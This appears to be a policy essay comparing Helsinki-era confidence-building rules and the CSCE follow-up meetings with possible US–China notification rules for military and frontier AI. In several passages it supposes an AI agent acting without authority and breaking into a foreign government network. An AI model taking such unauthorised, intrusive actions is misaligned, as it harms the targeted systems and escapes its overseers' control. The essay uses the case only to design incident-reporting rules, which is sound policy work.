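Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, argues that states inside and outside Europe should borrow from the Vienna Document to make military AI more predictable. He sorts the measures that others have proposed into two groups. The first concerns the software and includes publishing system cards, which describe what a model can and cannot do, and marking AI-generated data to show where it came from. The second concerns relations between states and includes hotlines, agreements to share information about incidents, joint crisis exercises, unofficial expert talks and declarations that humans will keep control over decisions to attack.

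He expects little from the software measures. States are reluctant to tell rivals where their military AI fails, and specialists are not sure they can test such systems well enough to verify much. He would therefore start with hardware. If a country sends drones with autonomous navigation to its border, he argues, its neighbours will care more about why the drones are there than about how well the navigation software works. Governments could explain deployments, budgets and doctrines without disclosing any code.

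This is sensible for drones, but it leaves out much of what Washington and Beijing are discussing. Miotto considers only AI in the kinds of weapon the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and excludes warships and nuclear command systems. The models that worry both governments most come from companies, run in data centres and are not deployed to borders.

A set of notification rules for those models could cover three kinds of event. The thresholds and times here are illustrations modelled on the manoeuvre rules, and no government has agreed to them:

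| Event | Possible threshold | How soon | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | An AI system acts without authority and reaches computers in the other country | Within a day | Admitting a failure to a rival |
| Large training run | Amount of computation | Weeks before it starts | Revealing commercial plans |
| Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Result on an agreed test | Before release | No agreed test |

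Incidents are probably the easiest place to begin. They are unplanned, so they can't be reported 42 days ahead. The closest Stockholm rule covered exercises held without warning to the troops, which a government had to report when they began. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government website. A rule like that of 1975 would let American officials choose whether to tell Beijing, while one like that of 1986 would require them to report, by a deadline and in a set format, which system the agent broke into, what it reached and whether anyone stopped it.

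Beijing would have a strong interest in such a notice, because an intrusion by a runaway agent may look much like one by American intelligence. The Stockholm Document also gave every state the right to "timely clarification" from any other. That right may be more useful here than a duty to report, since the victim might notice the intrusion first. Russia's conduct in 2022 shows the weakness of this arrangement. A government that had ordered the intrusion could falsely blame a malfunction.

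A large training run is more like a military manoeuvre, because it has a start date and a planned size that the company usually knows well in advance. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires a company to tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training of a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A computing threshold will not keep its meaning as well as a troop threshold does. Negotiators lowered the troop threshold as they grew used to the rules, in order to catch more exercises. A computing threshold might have to rise because ordinary models pass it, or fall because better methods let a smaller run produce an equally capable model. It would also need some equivalent of the "single operational command" clause, because a company could split one run into several. A Soviet general who announced an exercise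 revealed little of commercial value, but an American company that announced a training run six weeks ahead would be telling its competitors about its next product.

A rule on dangerous capabilities would most directly address what people fear, but it would be the hardest to write. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as, for example, a dangerous ability to attack computer networks, and on how to measure it. Without a common test, each could honestly report that it had nothing to notify. Bessent's plan for the two sides to compare their testing methods could be a start.

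### Counting troops and counting software

The analogy is strongest in the routine work of defining terms. The Stockholm delegates specified that "troops" included support troops, when several units counted as one exercise, and which details each notice had to contain. Without those definitions, two honest armies could have counted the same force differently and accused each other of cheating. AI officials need to define "incident" with the same care, and they can do so without trusting each other first. The aim of preventing accidental conflict also carries over, since neither government gains if it mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

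The military model breaks down on verification. A division on exercise fills roads and fields, and satellites could usually see it before an inspector arrived. The 1986 Stockholm Document noted that states could also rely on their own technical means. Software is much harder to observe. A satellite can find a data centre and an analyst can estimate its power use, but neither can tell whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or serving millions of ordinary users. A company can copy a model to another country in hours, and the same model may be harmless with one set of instructions and harmful with another.

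The step from promises at Helsinki to inspections at Stockholm may be much harder to repeat for AI. Four inspectors with binoculars could confirm within two days that an exercise was roughly the size its host had claimed. Inspectors of an AI incident would need the company's logs, and might struggle to show that nobody had edited them.

The manoeuvre rules also assumed that governments knew what their own armies were doing. In AI, companies learn of incidents first, and an American official cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not reported or has not yet understood. Any notification rule between states would therefore depend on reporting rules at home. If one government hears from its companies within a day and the other within a month, their promises to each other are unequal in practice, even if the wording is the same.

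One Stockholm clause might help with companies that work abroad. The state where an exercise took place had to give notice of it, even if none of its own troops took part. A similar rule for AI would require notice from the country that hosts the data centre, including a European country that rents computing power to American or Chinese firms. That government would have information that both great powers wanted. It would also have a reason to ask to receive every other country's notices, as Luxembourg and Malta routinely did with military notices after 1975.

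## The Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna meetings, 1977–1989

The Final Act was not a treaty, and its signatories set up no secretariat. They agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review how well each government was keeping its promises. After that, the process would continue only if each meeting arranged the next. Both superpowers at times considered ending a meeting early or leaving it, and West European and neutral diplomats did much of the work of keeping the process going.

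### A rule about the next meeting

Setting a date for the next meeting gave governments a reason to look respectable by then. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe monitored the Final Act for the American Congress. Its report on the first meeting, *Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1978), expected Eastern governments to remain "sporadically accommodating" to pressure over human rights. Commission members and staff sat in the American delegation, so the report partly judges their own work. A set date also gave people outside government a deadline. Before the Vienna meeting, citizens from both halves of Europe drafted a memorandum, *Giving Real Life to the Helsinki Accords*, addressed partly to the governments due to attend.

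The consensus rule normally favoured governments that wanted to block a decision. In the summer of 1977, however, the diplomats preparing for Belgrade agreed that the meeting could not end until it had fixed the date and place of the next one. A government that wanted no more meetings could no longer prevent them by withholding consent, because that would only prolong the current one. Western delegates gave up this requirement for the next meeting, in Madrid, in return for enough time there to review compliance.

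The neutral and non-aligned states and Romania proposed meetings at regular intervals, hoping that the CSCE would eventually become an institution. The Nine refused because they did not want an institution and preferred each meeting to decide on the next one. In 2026 the American and Chinese texts on the AI dialogue likewise gave a date only for the next exchange.

### Belgrade, 1977–78

The Belgrade meeting ran from 4 October 1977 to 9 March 1978, mostly behind closed doors. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, led President Jimmy Carter's delegation. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had secured Goldberg's appointment over the State Department's candidate, a career diplomat. Brzezinski saw human rights as a way to put the Soviet Union on the ideological defensive, according to Douglas Selvage's chapter on the superpowers in Peter and Wentker's *Die KSZE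 im Ost-West-Konflikt* (2012).

Diplomats at such meetings usually criticised abuses without naming the countries responsible. On 18 October Goldberg read from the French Communist newspaper *L'Humanité*, which had complained that Czechoslovakia would not let the paper's reporters cover the trial of four human rights campaigners. A French delegate then also named a country in a full session, and Goldberg later raised the arrests of Soviet campaigners. Yuri Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, threatened to walk out.

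West German and French leaders had disliked Carter's approach since the spring. Chancellor Schmidt told the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that West Germany had received 80,000 resettlers from the East since Helsinki and did not want to endanger this. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said that Carter had "broken the code" by attacking Soviet leaders in public. Both preferred to raise cases privately, and both cared more about getting people out and reuniting families, which came under Basket III, than about the freedom of dissidents inside the Eastern bloc.

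Goldberg also pressed human rights hard at Belgrade because doing so could help persuade Congress to accept SALT II, a new treaty on strategic arms. He told Per Fischer, the head of the West German delegation, that Washington had practically dropped human rights from its own talks with Moscow, and that Belgrade was "meaningless" compared with the treaty. West Germany was therefore risking its gains on family contacts partly for a bargain between the superpowers.

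Soviet diplomats tried to widen this split. They hinted to West German and Canadian delegates that Moscow might cut the passport fee from about 300 roubles to 200 and set a deadline for deciding emigration requests. It would do so on its own, they said, because a written promise would look like surrender to American pressure. The delegates then spent about seven weeks on competing drafts of a final text:

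| 1978 | Put forward by | Content | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Soviet Union | Brief text on détente, with one sentence on humanitarian matters | Western and neutral states and Romania found it inadequate |
| 1 February | Neutral and non-aligned states | Measures on human contacts and a mention of the human rights principle | West accepted it as a basis; Soviet side refused |
| 16 February | France | Soviet phrases combined with Western and neutral ideas | Did not break the deadlock |
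| 21 February | NATO states and Ireland | 18 pages, including a right for private groups to point out violations | Soviet side called it interference |
| Early March | NATO states | Short factual text | Basis of the document adopted on 8 March |

The British government told Parliament that the West had been ready to negotiate on the neutral states' draft and that the Soviet bloc had refused (Hansard, 1978). In the final document, the participants acknowledged that they disagreed about compliance and had reached no consensus on new proposals. The document's main practical result was the Madrid meeting.

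Moscow wanted to set a date only for the preparatory talks in Madrid and let those talks decide when the main meeting would start. Western and neutral delegates feared that the preparations would then never end. Danish diplomats, speaking for the Nine, did much of the bargaining along with Swedish diplomats, who were good at reconciling the two sides. They got a firm opening date of 11 November 1980 for the main meeting.

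### Madrid and the French proposal

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter responded by postponing the ratification of SALT II, cutting grain sales and boycotting the Moscow Olympics. Schmidt and Giscard warned in February 1980 that détente "would not withstand another blow of that kind", which implied that it had survived this one. West German and French trade with the Soviet Union continued to grow. By Soviet figures, Soviet imports from West Germany rose 31 per cent in the first nine months of 1980 and those from France 33 per cent. This trade gave Moscow a strong reason to stay on good terms with Western Europe, which it also hoped to separate from Washington.

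Soviet negotiators tried to leave as little time as possible for criticism at Madrid. Preparatory talks that should have taken two or three weeks took nine, according to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983). At midnight on 10 November there was still no agenda. The main meeting opened the next day anyway, because the date had been settled at Belgrade. Four days later, the Soviet side accepted rules much like those used at Belgrade.

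The French proposal then gave Moscow a reason to stay in the talks. In January 1978 Giscard had called for a European disarmament conference covering the continent from the Atlantic to the Urals. Soviet leaders also wanted a disarmament conference, mainly because they hoped it would help stop NATO's plan to station new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. But they did not want it to cover Soviet territory as far as the Urals.

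Max Kampelman, a lawyer whom Carter had appointed to the delegation and whom Reagan kept on as its head, agreed to support the French proposal if the West Europeans would support, or at least tolerate, the American position on human rights. The Reagan administration approved the arrangement in February 1981. The same month Brezhnev accepted the Urals as the eastern limit, provided that the West extended its own zone accordingly.

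Moscow also made concessions on family reunification. By June 1981 its delegates had provisionally agreed that governments should normally decide applications within six months and should not take away people's jobs or housing for applying again. Many of these rules were aimed at East Germany, whose law gave people no basis for leaving to join relatives. Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister for state security, went to Moscow in July and apparently objected. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, answered that the West attached "the utmost importance to Basket III" and that a decision on a disarmament conference seemed possible.

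American officials wanted to end the Madrid meeting by mid-July 1981 and then, when that failed, by Christmas. Their European allies wanted to continue until the Soviet concessions were in a signed text. In early December, according to East German intelligence reports cited by Selvage, the American, British and Dutch delegations planned to bring the talks close to collapse, hoping to make Moscow accept a text that postponed the disarmament conference. The West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his embassies to lobby the other NATO governments against this plan. On 10 and 11 December the NATO ministers agreed to continue the meeting in 1982, using a compromise draft that the neutral and non-aligned states were preparing.

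### Martial law in Poland

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, under Soviet pressure, imposed martial law in Poland and broke up the independent trade union Solidarity. Three days later, eight neutral and non-aligned delegations formally presented their 33-page draft. Douglas Hurd, a British minister, later told Parliament that much of it was language the delegations had already provisionally agreed (Hansard, *Madrid conference*). The sponsors had collected the settled passages and proposed a middle position on the rest. Their draft included a meeting of experts on human rights but left out protection for groups that monitored the Final Act.

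Reagan wanted to abandon the process. On 22 December he told the National Security Council that declaring Helsinki "null and void would hit them hard". Secretary of State Alexander Haig answered, "Europe will go bonkers if we do that", and CIA director William Casey also advised against an immediate break. Reagan turned to economic sanctions instead.

The European Community's ten members did not want a trade war with Moscow. Their foreign ministers proposed to use the Madrid meeting to condemn martial law in Poland, with "no business as usual" at the meeting until martial law ended. They meant this as a substitute for the sanctions Reagan wanted, and it gave him a reason to send his delegation back to Madrid. Haig wanted to adjourn as soon as the speeches were over, but the allies persuaded him not to.

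When the meeting resumed in February 1982, a Polish diplomat was chairing and tried to close the session before several Western ministers had spoken. This annoyed the neutral delegations so much that many of them joined in the criticism. By March the NATO delegations wanted to adjourn, but the Soviet delegation had orders to stay until the meeting had discussed something other than Poland. Edouard Brunner, the head of the Swiss delegation, arranged several formal sessions on the neutral draft, at which Western delegates sat in silence. This allowed Moscow to say that the draft had been discussed, while the West could still say that it had not negotiated. The meeting then adjourned until November.

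The Americans were not certain to return. In September Kampelman and the Danish ambassador, Thomas Rechnagel, helped the Western delegations tentatively agree that the Americans would come back as long as the talks focused on Poland. West German diplomats also argued that voters in Western Europe would not accept the new missiles if NATO seemed to be refusing a disarmament conference. In October the NATO ministers agreed on another exchange. The United States would negotiate on a final text that included the conference, and the allies would back new demands on human rights, including the right to form free trade unions.

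### The last compromises at Madrid

The neutral and non-aligned states produced a second draft in March 1983. The British government called it "a useful basis" (Hansard, 1983), but the West thought it weak on human rights. The neutral and non-aligned heads of government also wrote to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to warn that endless negotiation would erode the aims of the CSCE (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, summary of *Heads of Government of non-aligned and neutral states message to MT*).

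The Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, proposed the final compromise on 17 June. Spain had joined NATO the year before, so he was mediating from inside one of the alliances. His proposal split the remaining differences evenly but included what Washington most wanted, a meeting of experts on human contacts. Soviet negotiators had firmly opposed that meeting, then suddenly accepted it. Selvage attributes the reversal to the approaching missile deployments, which made the disarmament conference more urgent for Moscow.

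On 15 July every state except Malta agreed to the text. Malta wanted a separate meeting on security in the Mediterranean and held out until 6 September, when it accepted a Swedish compromise. Consensus protected small states only while the others were willing to wait. Malta probably gave way more because the other thirty-four governments had decided to go ahead without it than because of the compromise.

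Soviet aircraft had shot down a Korean airliner a few days earlier, killing 269 people, and the closing speeches were bitter. The participating states still adopted the 38-page document. It mandated the talks on military confidence-building that opened in Stockholm in 1984, and scheduled meetings on human rights in Ottawa, human contacts in Bern and culture in Budapest. It also set the next general review for Vienna in November 1986.

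### Vienna, 1986–89

The Vienna meeting lasted from 4 November 1986 to 19 January 1989. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power, and neither superpower seems to have wanted to leave. Zagorski explains in *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE* that Soviet officials took up the debate on human rights to move relations with the West from confrontation to cooperation, and that the debate also played a part in power struggles in Moscow. In May 1988 the neutral and non-aligned states again supplied a full draft. Romania resisted most strongly at the end, accepting the final text but saying it would not be bound by the parts it had opposed.

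The delegates agreed on a procedure for complaints about human rights, later called the Vienna Mechanism. A government could ask another for information about a case. The OSCE's *CSCE Third Follow-up Meeting begins in Vienna* stresses that the other government had to reply, although nobody could force it to answer truthfully or to release anyone. The first government could also request a bilateral meeting and, if it was not satisfied, report the case and the answers at later CSCE meetings. Three conferences on human rights followed, in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991.

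The Vienna meeting also produced mandates for two military negotiations. All thirty-five states would continue the work of the Stockholm conference from March 1989. The twenty-three members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would negotiate separately on reducing their conventional forces, such as tanks and artillery. The neutral and non-aligned states had supplied drafts for twelve years, but they had no seat in these second talks, which most affected the armies around them. The participants promised to brief them at least twice in every round and to take their views into account.

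### Naming names

Goldberg named seven victims at Belgrade, and the Americans named 119 at Madrid. Fischer blamed both Goldberg and Soviet refusals for Belgrade's failure to produce anything on human contacts. He had some evidence, since the Soviet ambassador in Washington told Vance in February 1978 that Moscow would accept no text that could serve as a new basis for attacks on its human rights record. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe disagreed, arguing that a softer approach would have made the meeting sterile without improving its final document.

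Madrid is a fairly good test of Fischer's explanation. The Americans named many more people there, several allies joined in, and the Soviet Union still signed a much fuller document. Naming violations therefore cannot have been enough to prevent an agreement. The main difference was that at Madrid Moscow badly wanted the disarmament conference, while it had wanted nothing as much at Belgrade. Soviet delegates had also become used to criticism and reacted more calmly.

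Judging by the results, Kampelman's version of open criticism worked better than Goldberg's. Goldberg named violators although his allies feared that this would wreck the meeting, while Kampelman first won their support by backing the French proposal. But Kampelman's method also depended on the Europeans, who repeatedly stopped Washington from ending the meeting before the Soviets had agreed to American demands. The family provisions, which mattered most to Bonn, were largely settled by mid-1981. The meetings of experts on human rights and human contacts came later, because the Americans held out for them.

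Neither approach did much for the people whose names were read out. According to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, more than 500 people went to prison in the Soviet Union for Helsinki-related activities while the Madrid meeting was in session, although campaigners there still asked Western delegates to publicise their cases. On 20 January 1977, the day Carter took office, Soviet leaders approved the arrest of leading members of the Moscow monitoring group, so his letters and speeches as president cannot have caused those arrests. Quiet diplomacy worked better for families who wanted to leave than for dissidents who wanted to stay and change their country. The Vienna procedure allowed both methods, since a government could begin with a private request and still raise the case by name in front of the other thirty-three governments.

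## What the nonbinding Helsinki commitments changed

The Soviet Union and its allies broke parts of the Final Act throughout the follow-up meetings, but some scholars think it still changed the Eastern bloc. Thomas (2001) makes the best-known case for this in *The Helsinki Effect*, arguing that the Final Act's human rights standards contributed directly to the fall of communism by changing the agenda between East and West and giving opposition groups a common platform.

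Political scientists call the general pattern a "boomerang effect". A government signs a human rights agreement to gain something abroad, and later its own dissidents and foreign diplomats press it until it has to act on what it signed. In *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark call Helsinki one of the standard examples but doubt much of this account.

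### Orlov's group and Charter 77

In the Final Act, each CSCE government agreed to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". Brezhnev was proud of the agreement and, according to the National Security Archive (2006), believed he had an understanding with the Americans that it meant fixed borders and no interference in internal affairs. Soviet newspapers printed the text, so readers could quote the government's own promises back to it. Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, think that publication encouraged Soviet citizens to organise.

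On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced a group in Moscow that would monitor how the Soviet Union was keeping those promises. Its members collected cases of persecution by the authorities and tried to get this information to the governments that had signed the Final Act. That November the KGB complained in *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (1976), a secret report to the party's Central Committee, that the group was casting doubt on Soviet sincerity and counting on public opinion in the West. Orlov had told an American diplomat that Washington should recognise the group and use its information at Belgrade. Yuri Andropov, who signed the report, had an interest in making dissidents look like foreign agents, but he seems to have understood Orlov's plan correctly on this point. Similar groups formed in Lithuania and Ukraine that autumn, and in Georgia and Armenia in 1977.

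In Czechoslovakia, three prominent dissenters called on their government to carry out the Helsinki commitments as early as 8 November 1975, according to *Socialism and Human Rights*, an article on Charter 77 and the Prague Spring. In December 1976 a larger circle around the playwright Václav Havel began collecting signatures for a declaration they called Charter 77. About ten people went round with signature cards and left no copies behind, and the organisers put false dates on their drafts to mislead the police.

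On 6 January 1977 the police stopped Havel's car and seized the signed declaration before he could deliver it to parliament. According to the National Security Archive (2007), friends of the organisers had already taken the text to journalists in Munich over Christmas, and newspapers in Frankfurt, London, Paris and Milan published it on 7 January. Within three weeks a State Department spokesman had commented on it and a congressman had asked for the full text to go into the Congressional Record.

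Charter 77 complicates the case for Helsinki's influence because its signatories relied first on binding law. RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997) opens with two UN covenants on human rights, which Czechoslovakia had ratified and then published in its official collection of laws in October 1976. The signatories went through the covenants article by article and concluded that basic rights in their country existed "on paper only". They mentioned the Final Act mainly as confirmation of the covenants, and the spokesmen of Charter 77 used it the same way in their letter to parliament. Helsinki gave their legal claim an audience of foreign governments. It also influenced the Charter's name, which the signatories chose partly because the Belgrade meeting would take place in 1977.

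The Czechoslovak files also contain one of the clearest signs that the authorities were holding back. By 1 April the police had interrogated 251 people, but the party leadership had decided that prosecutors should not charge anyone merely for signing the Charter and should find other grounds. This decision changed the charges more than the outcome, as in October 1979 a court convicted six signatories of subversion and sentenced them to between two and five years in prison.

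### Reports to the West

Dissidents who collected cases needed someone abroad to use them. In June 1976 the American Congress set up the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission, with six senators, six members of the House and officials from the State, Defense and Commerce Departments. The National Security Archive credits the Moscow group with persuading Representative Millicent Fenwick to lead its creation. That is doubtful, because Fenwick met dissidents in Moscow in August 1975 and introduced her bill that autumn, months before Orlov's group existed.

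The commission gave Washington a permanent body to collect the reports. In May 1978 its staff published a volume of dissident documents from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and its members could question an administration that would have preferred to conduct diplomacy on its own. Helsinki Watch, a private American group founded the same year, did similar work and helped set up an international federation of Helsinki committees in 1982. Western embassies in Warsaw Pact countries also reported home on how far their host governments were carrying out the Final Act.

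Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* argues that this network made human rights a central part of East–West diplomacy. She describes the activists as a "36th player" alongside the thirty-five governments. Bloed's (2023) review of the book finds this convincing for Western governments, because the groups had information about abuses that government agencies lacked. The names that American delegates read out at Belgrade and Madrid are good evidence for Snyder's argument.

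Americans also used Helsinki to press their own government for change. Campaigners for looser immigration laws cited American participation in the CSCE, as did the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the country's main civil rights organisation.

### Gorbachev and the Moscow conference

Soviet diplomats surprised the Vienna meeting by proposing a CSCE conference on human rights in Moscow. Western delegations suspected a trick, and human rights groups disagreed about the proposal. To win support, the Soviet government invited Helsinki Watch and the Helsinki Commission to Moscow. Gorbachev also released political prisoners, gave exit visas to people who had waited years for them, and let more Soviet citizens travel to the West.

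This is probably the strongest evidence for the Helsinki effect, because Moscow visibly made concessions to get something that only the CSCE states could give. Still, Snyder (2011), in *Perhaps Without You, Our Revolution Would Not Be*, claims only that the Helsinki process was "one factor" in Gorbachev's thinking about human rights. The chapter takes its title from a February 1990 speech in which Havel, then president of Czechoslovakia, thanked Helsinki Watch.

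Even so, Bloed thinks she slightly overestimates the activists' influence. He points out that an invitation to Helsinki Watch does not show that the group had influenced the Soviet proposal, and that the new leaders in Moscow had decided for themselves that the country could not develop without changing its human rights policy. Bloed helped found the Netherlands Helsinki Committee, so he had no obvious reason to understate the movement's influence.

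Human rights ideas also reached Gorbachev's circle by other routes. In December 1975, prompted by criticism from the French and Italian Communist parties, Andropov gave the party leadership a report on political prisoners. He counted 860 prisoners and another 63,108 people whom the KGB had called in for warnings between 1971 and 1974. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, heard about the report and recorded his astonishment in his diary, according to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016).

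Eastern bloc governments also planned a Socialist Declaration of Human Rights as propaganda, but reformers in the ruling parties used the project for their own purposes, as Richardson-Little and colleagues describe. Both cases suggest that some Communist officials were changing their minds, and the pressure did not come mainly from Orlov or Havel in either case.

### Arrests and emigration

The Soviet authorities crushed the Moscow group. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Most of the other founders also went to prison or into exile. In September 1982, when only three members were still free, Elena Bonner announced that the group was closing. In 1985 the CIA concluded that Moscow had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

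The National Security Archive found unusually few arrests of activists in 1975 and 1976, because the KGB did not want to damage détente or embarrass the Communist parties of Western Europe. By 1977 the Soviet leadership saw the groups as more dangerous and détente as less useful. Arrests rose markedly in 1979 and peaked in 1983. The Final Act had not changed in those years, so it cannot explain on its own why the police were cautious in 1976 and harsh in 1983. The police became harsher as Soviet leaders hoped to get less from the West.

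Emigration followed those hopes even more closely. About 35,000 Soviet Jews left in 1973, two years before the Final Act. A record of about 51,000 left in 1979, when Moscow wanted the American Senate to ratify SALT II, and fewer than 1,000 left in 1984. There were also many arrests in 1979. Soviet leaders seem to have let people go to please Washington while imprisoning those who stayed and complained.

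Orlov's own release came from bargaining of this kind. In 1986 Gorbachev's government sent him to the United States as part of a deal that settled a spy scandal and prepared the way for the Reykjavik summit with President Reagan. The superpowers arranged this between themselves, but American officials would hardly have asked for Orlov if his group had never written a report, so the Final Act probably helped him. In 1990 a Russian court, following a change that had already happened in Moscow, annulled his conviction, noting that his letters had criticised breaches of international human rights agreements.

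### Older sources of dissent

Soviet citizens were invoking human rights well before Helsinki. The KGB report of 1976 listed organised groups from 1969, 1970 and 1973 and claimed to have broken up or contained all three. Richardson-Little and colleagues add that Communist governments had themselves encouraged this language. After hearing for years that they had these rights, people began to ask for them. Socialist states had long claimed that their version of human rights was superior to the West's, and all those in Europe had ratified the two UN covenants by 1975, before Britain in 1976 and France in 1980.

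Poland fits Thomas's account least well. Intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee in 1976 to help persecuted strikers, and when it spoke to workers it avoided the language of human rights and talked about problems in their factories. Solidarity, which had about ten million members at its height, at first framed its demands as social and economic rights that the state had always promised. Solidarity was the largest opposition movement in the bloc, but it probably owed less to the Final Act than the small circles in Moscow and Prague did.

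This objection is weaker against the narrower claim that Helsinki gave existing dissidents a better method. Orlov's group had a foreign meeting to write for, unlike the 1969 group, and the KGB took six years to shut Orlov's group down.

### Why the governments fell in 1989

In 1979 the State Department called Charter 77's prospects "bleak", because the Czechoslovak government had the means to suppress it and few people outside the intelligentsia supported it. In 1989 Havel went from prison to the presidency. The State Department had judged the balance inside Czechoslovakia correctly, but it could not have known that a Soviet leader would refuse to send troops.

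Gorbachev's refusal to intervene explains the events of 1989 more directly than any diplomatic text. Brezhnev signed the Final Act but still pushed the Polish government towards martial law in 1981. Under Gorbachev, Communist governments in Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia all lost power without Soviet intervention. Economic decline had made the empire expensive and reform urgent. In *The End of the Cold War*, Blanton lists internal reform, economic disparity and diplomacy together as causes, and warns against assuming the outcome was inevitable.

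Economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want change, but it did not oblige him to free prisoners or offer Moscow as the site of a human rights conference. China's leaders also reformed their economy in the 1980s, but they sent troops against demonstrators in June 1989. Some of the difference must come from the ideas Gorbachev and his advisers had formed about how a respectable European government behaves. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) treats the Helsinki bargain as a contest over legitimacy, in which Soviet leaders sought Western approval and accepted standards that later counted against them. That reading fits Gorbachev better than Brezhnev, who wanted the approval but ignored the standards.

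Critics also object that Moscow won acceptance of the borders it wanted in return. But West Germany had already accepted those borders in its eastern treaties, so the Final Act mostly added more countries' signatures. The Act also allowed borders to change by agreement, which is how the two German states united in 1990.

The evidence therefore supports a smaller Helsinki effect than the one in Thomas's book. The Final Act gave dissidents foreign attention, which sometimes made the police more careful, and it gave Western governments something to demand when Gorbachev wanted a favour. The evidence that it brought down any government is much weaker.

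### A nonbinding promise on AI

The Helsinki method needed a text, people willing to quote it to their own government, outsiders who would publish what those people reported, and another meeting at which officials had to answer. Neither government has published a text of the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions using AI. Suppose they issued one that also included a promise to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

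In the United States, the people most likely to quote a nonbinding AI agreement with China would be engineers at AI companies, retired officers and advocacy groups. If a company's agent broke into a Chinese network and the government didn't tell Beijing, an employee could tell a journalist or a congressional committee. She might lose her job, and could go to prison if the material was classified, but the story would probably come out. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, could assess the technical claims. Congress already has a suitable body in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which it set up in 2000 on the model of the Helsinki Commission to report on human rights and the rule of law there. It would need a wider mandate to cover AI, and like the Helsinki Commission, it would probably watch the other side more closely than its own.

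Chinese citizens have already tried the Charter 77 method. In December 2008 the writer Liu Xiaobo and about 300 others published Charter 08, whose name recalled the Czechoslovak document. They pointed out that China had signed the same two UN covenants. A Beijing court later sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison. Charter 08 also called for an end to one-party rule, so a complaint about AI might bring a milder response, though one about the Chinese army's use of AI might not.

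The people best placed to quote an AI promise in China are senior scientists such as Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who has signed international statements on AI risk. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, follows Chinese AI safety research and publishes on it in English. Both could remind officials of the promise in private, or write about what the two countries should do next, as Xiao Qian has done. It is hard to imagine the scientists or Concordia AI publishing evidence that the army or a Chinese company had broken the promise.

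Foreign monitors would have one advantage Helsinki Watch lacked. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so a laboratory in London or Berlin can test them without a source in Beijing. Such tests can reveal a model's capabilities, but not whether an officer approved a strike or a company hid an intrusion.

The US-China talks also lack a regular meeting like Belgrade, where other governments could hear a complaint. The closest equivalent for AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a European delegate could ask Washington and Beijing about the same incident on the same day. Neither would have to reply, since the Global Dialogue has no equivalent of the Vienna procedure.

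Most disclosures of breaches would probably come from American employees, journalists and testers, and American officials would have to answer for them while Chinese officials mostly would not. The same kind of imbalance favoured the West after 1975, which Moscow had not expected when it signed the Helsinki Final Act. American negotiators can anticipate the imbalance this time, so they have reason to prefer promises that foreigners can check from outside, such as limits on what a published model will do.

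## European influence on US–Soviet nuclear talks

At the CSCE even Luxembourg could block a text, but most European governments had no veto over nuclear agreements, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated these mainly with each other. Europeans could still influence the talks when the Americans needed something from them, such as territory for tests or bases, their consent as allies, or, in 1987, missiles that belonged to West Germany.

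### Macmillan and the test ban

Britain joined the United States and the Soviet Union in the first of these negotiations, the test-ban talks that opened in Geneva in October 1958. All three countries had tested nuclear weapons by then. Pressure from allies was one concern behind the American position, according to the National Security Archive, which published sixty-five declassified documents on the negotiations.

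The main difficulty was underground testing. Instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders saw these visits as a licence to spy.

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, visited Moscow in February 1959 and suggested to Nikita Khrushchev that the two sides agree on a small fixed number of inspections a year, without trying to prove how many were scientifically necessary. A government that wanted to cheat could not know which tremors inspectors would choose to investigate. Khrushchev liked the idea, but American officials wanted the number of inspections to depend on the number of unexplained tremors. In March 1960 Macmillan flew to the United States and helped persuade Eisenhower to accept a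 temporary pause in small underground tests as part of a treaty. The collapse of the Paris summit in May ended hopes of an early agreement.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and President Kennedy wanted to test in the atmosphere again. The best site was Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific. Macmillan agreed to let him use it but pressed for a new approach to Moscow on disarmament at the same time. Washington listened to Macmillan because Kennedy needed the island, though Macmillan could hardly have refused without damaging Britain's own nuclear programme, which relied on American help. The chapter *The Search for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* in *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War* calls it a paradox that he pursued an independent deterrent so tenaciously while campaigning for a test ban. American help eased the conflict between these aims. The United States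 had shared weapon designs with Britain since 1958, so Britain needed fewer tests than France, which refused to sign the eventual treaty.

In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. Washington and Moscow then planned to discuss the offer by themselves. Although Britain was a nuclear power, Macmillan had to ask to take part. He did so on 13 January 1963, and Kennedy agreed the same day, according to the State Department's *January 1963*.

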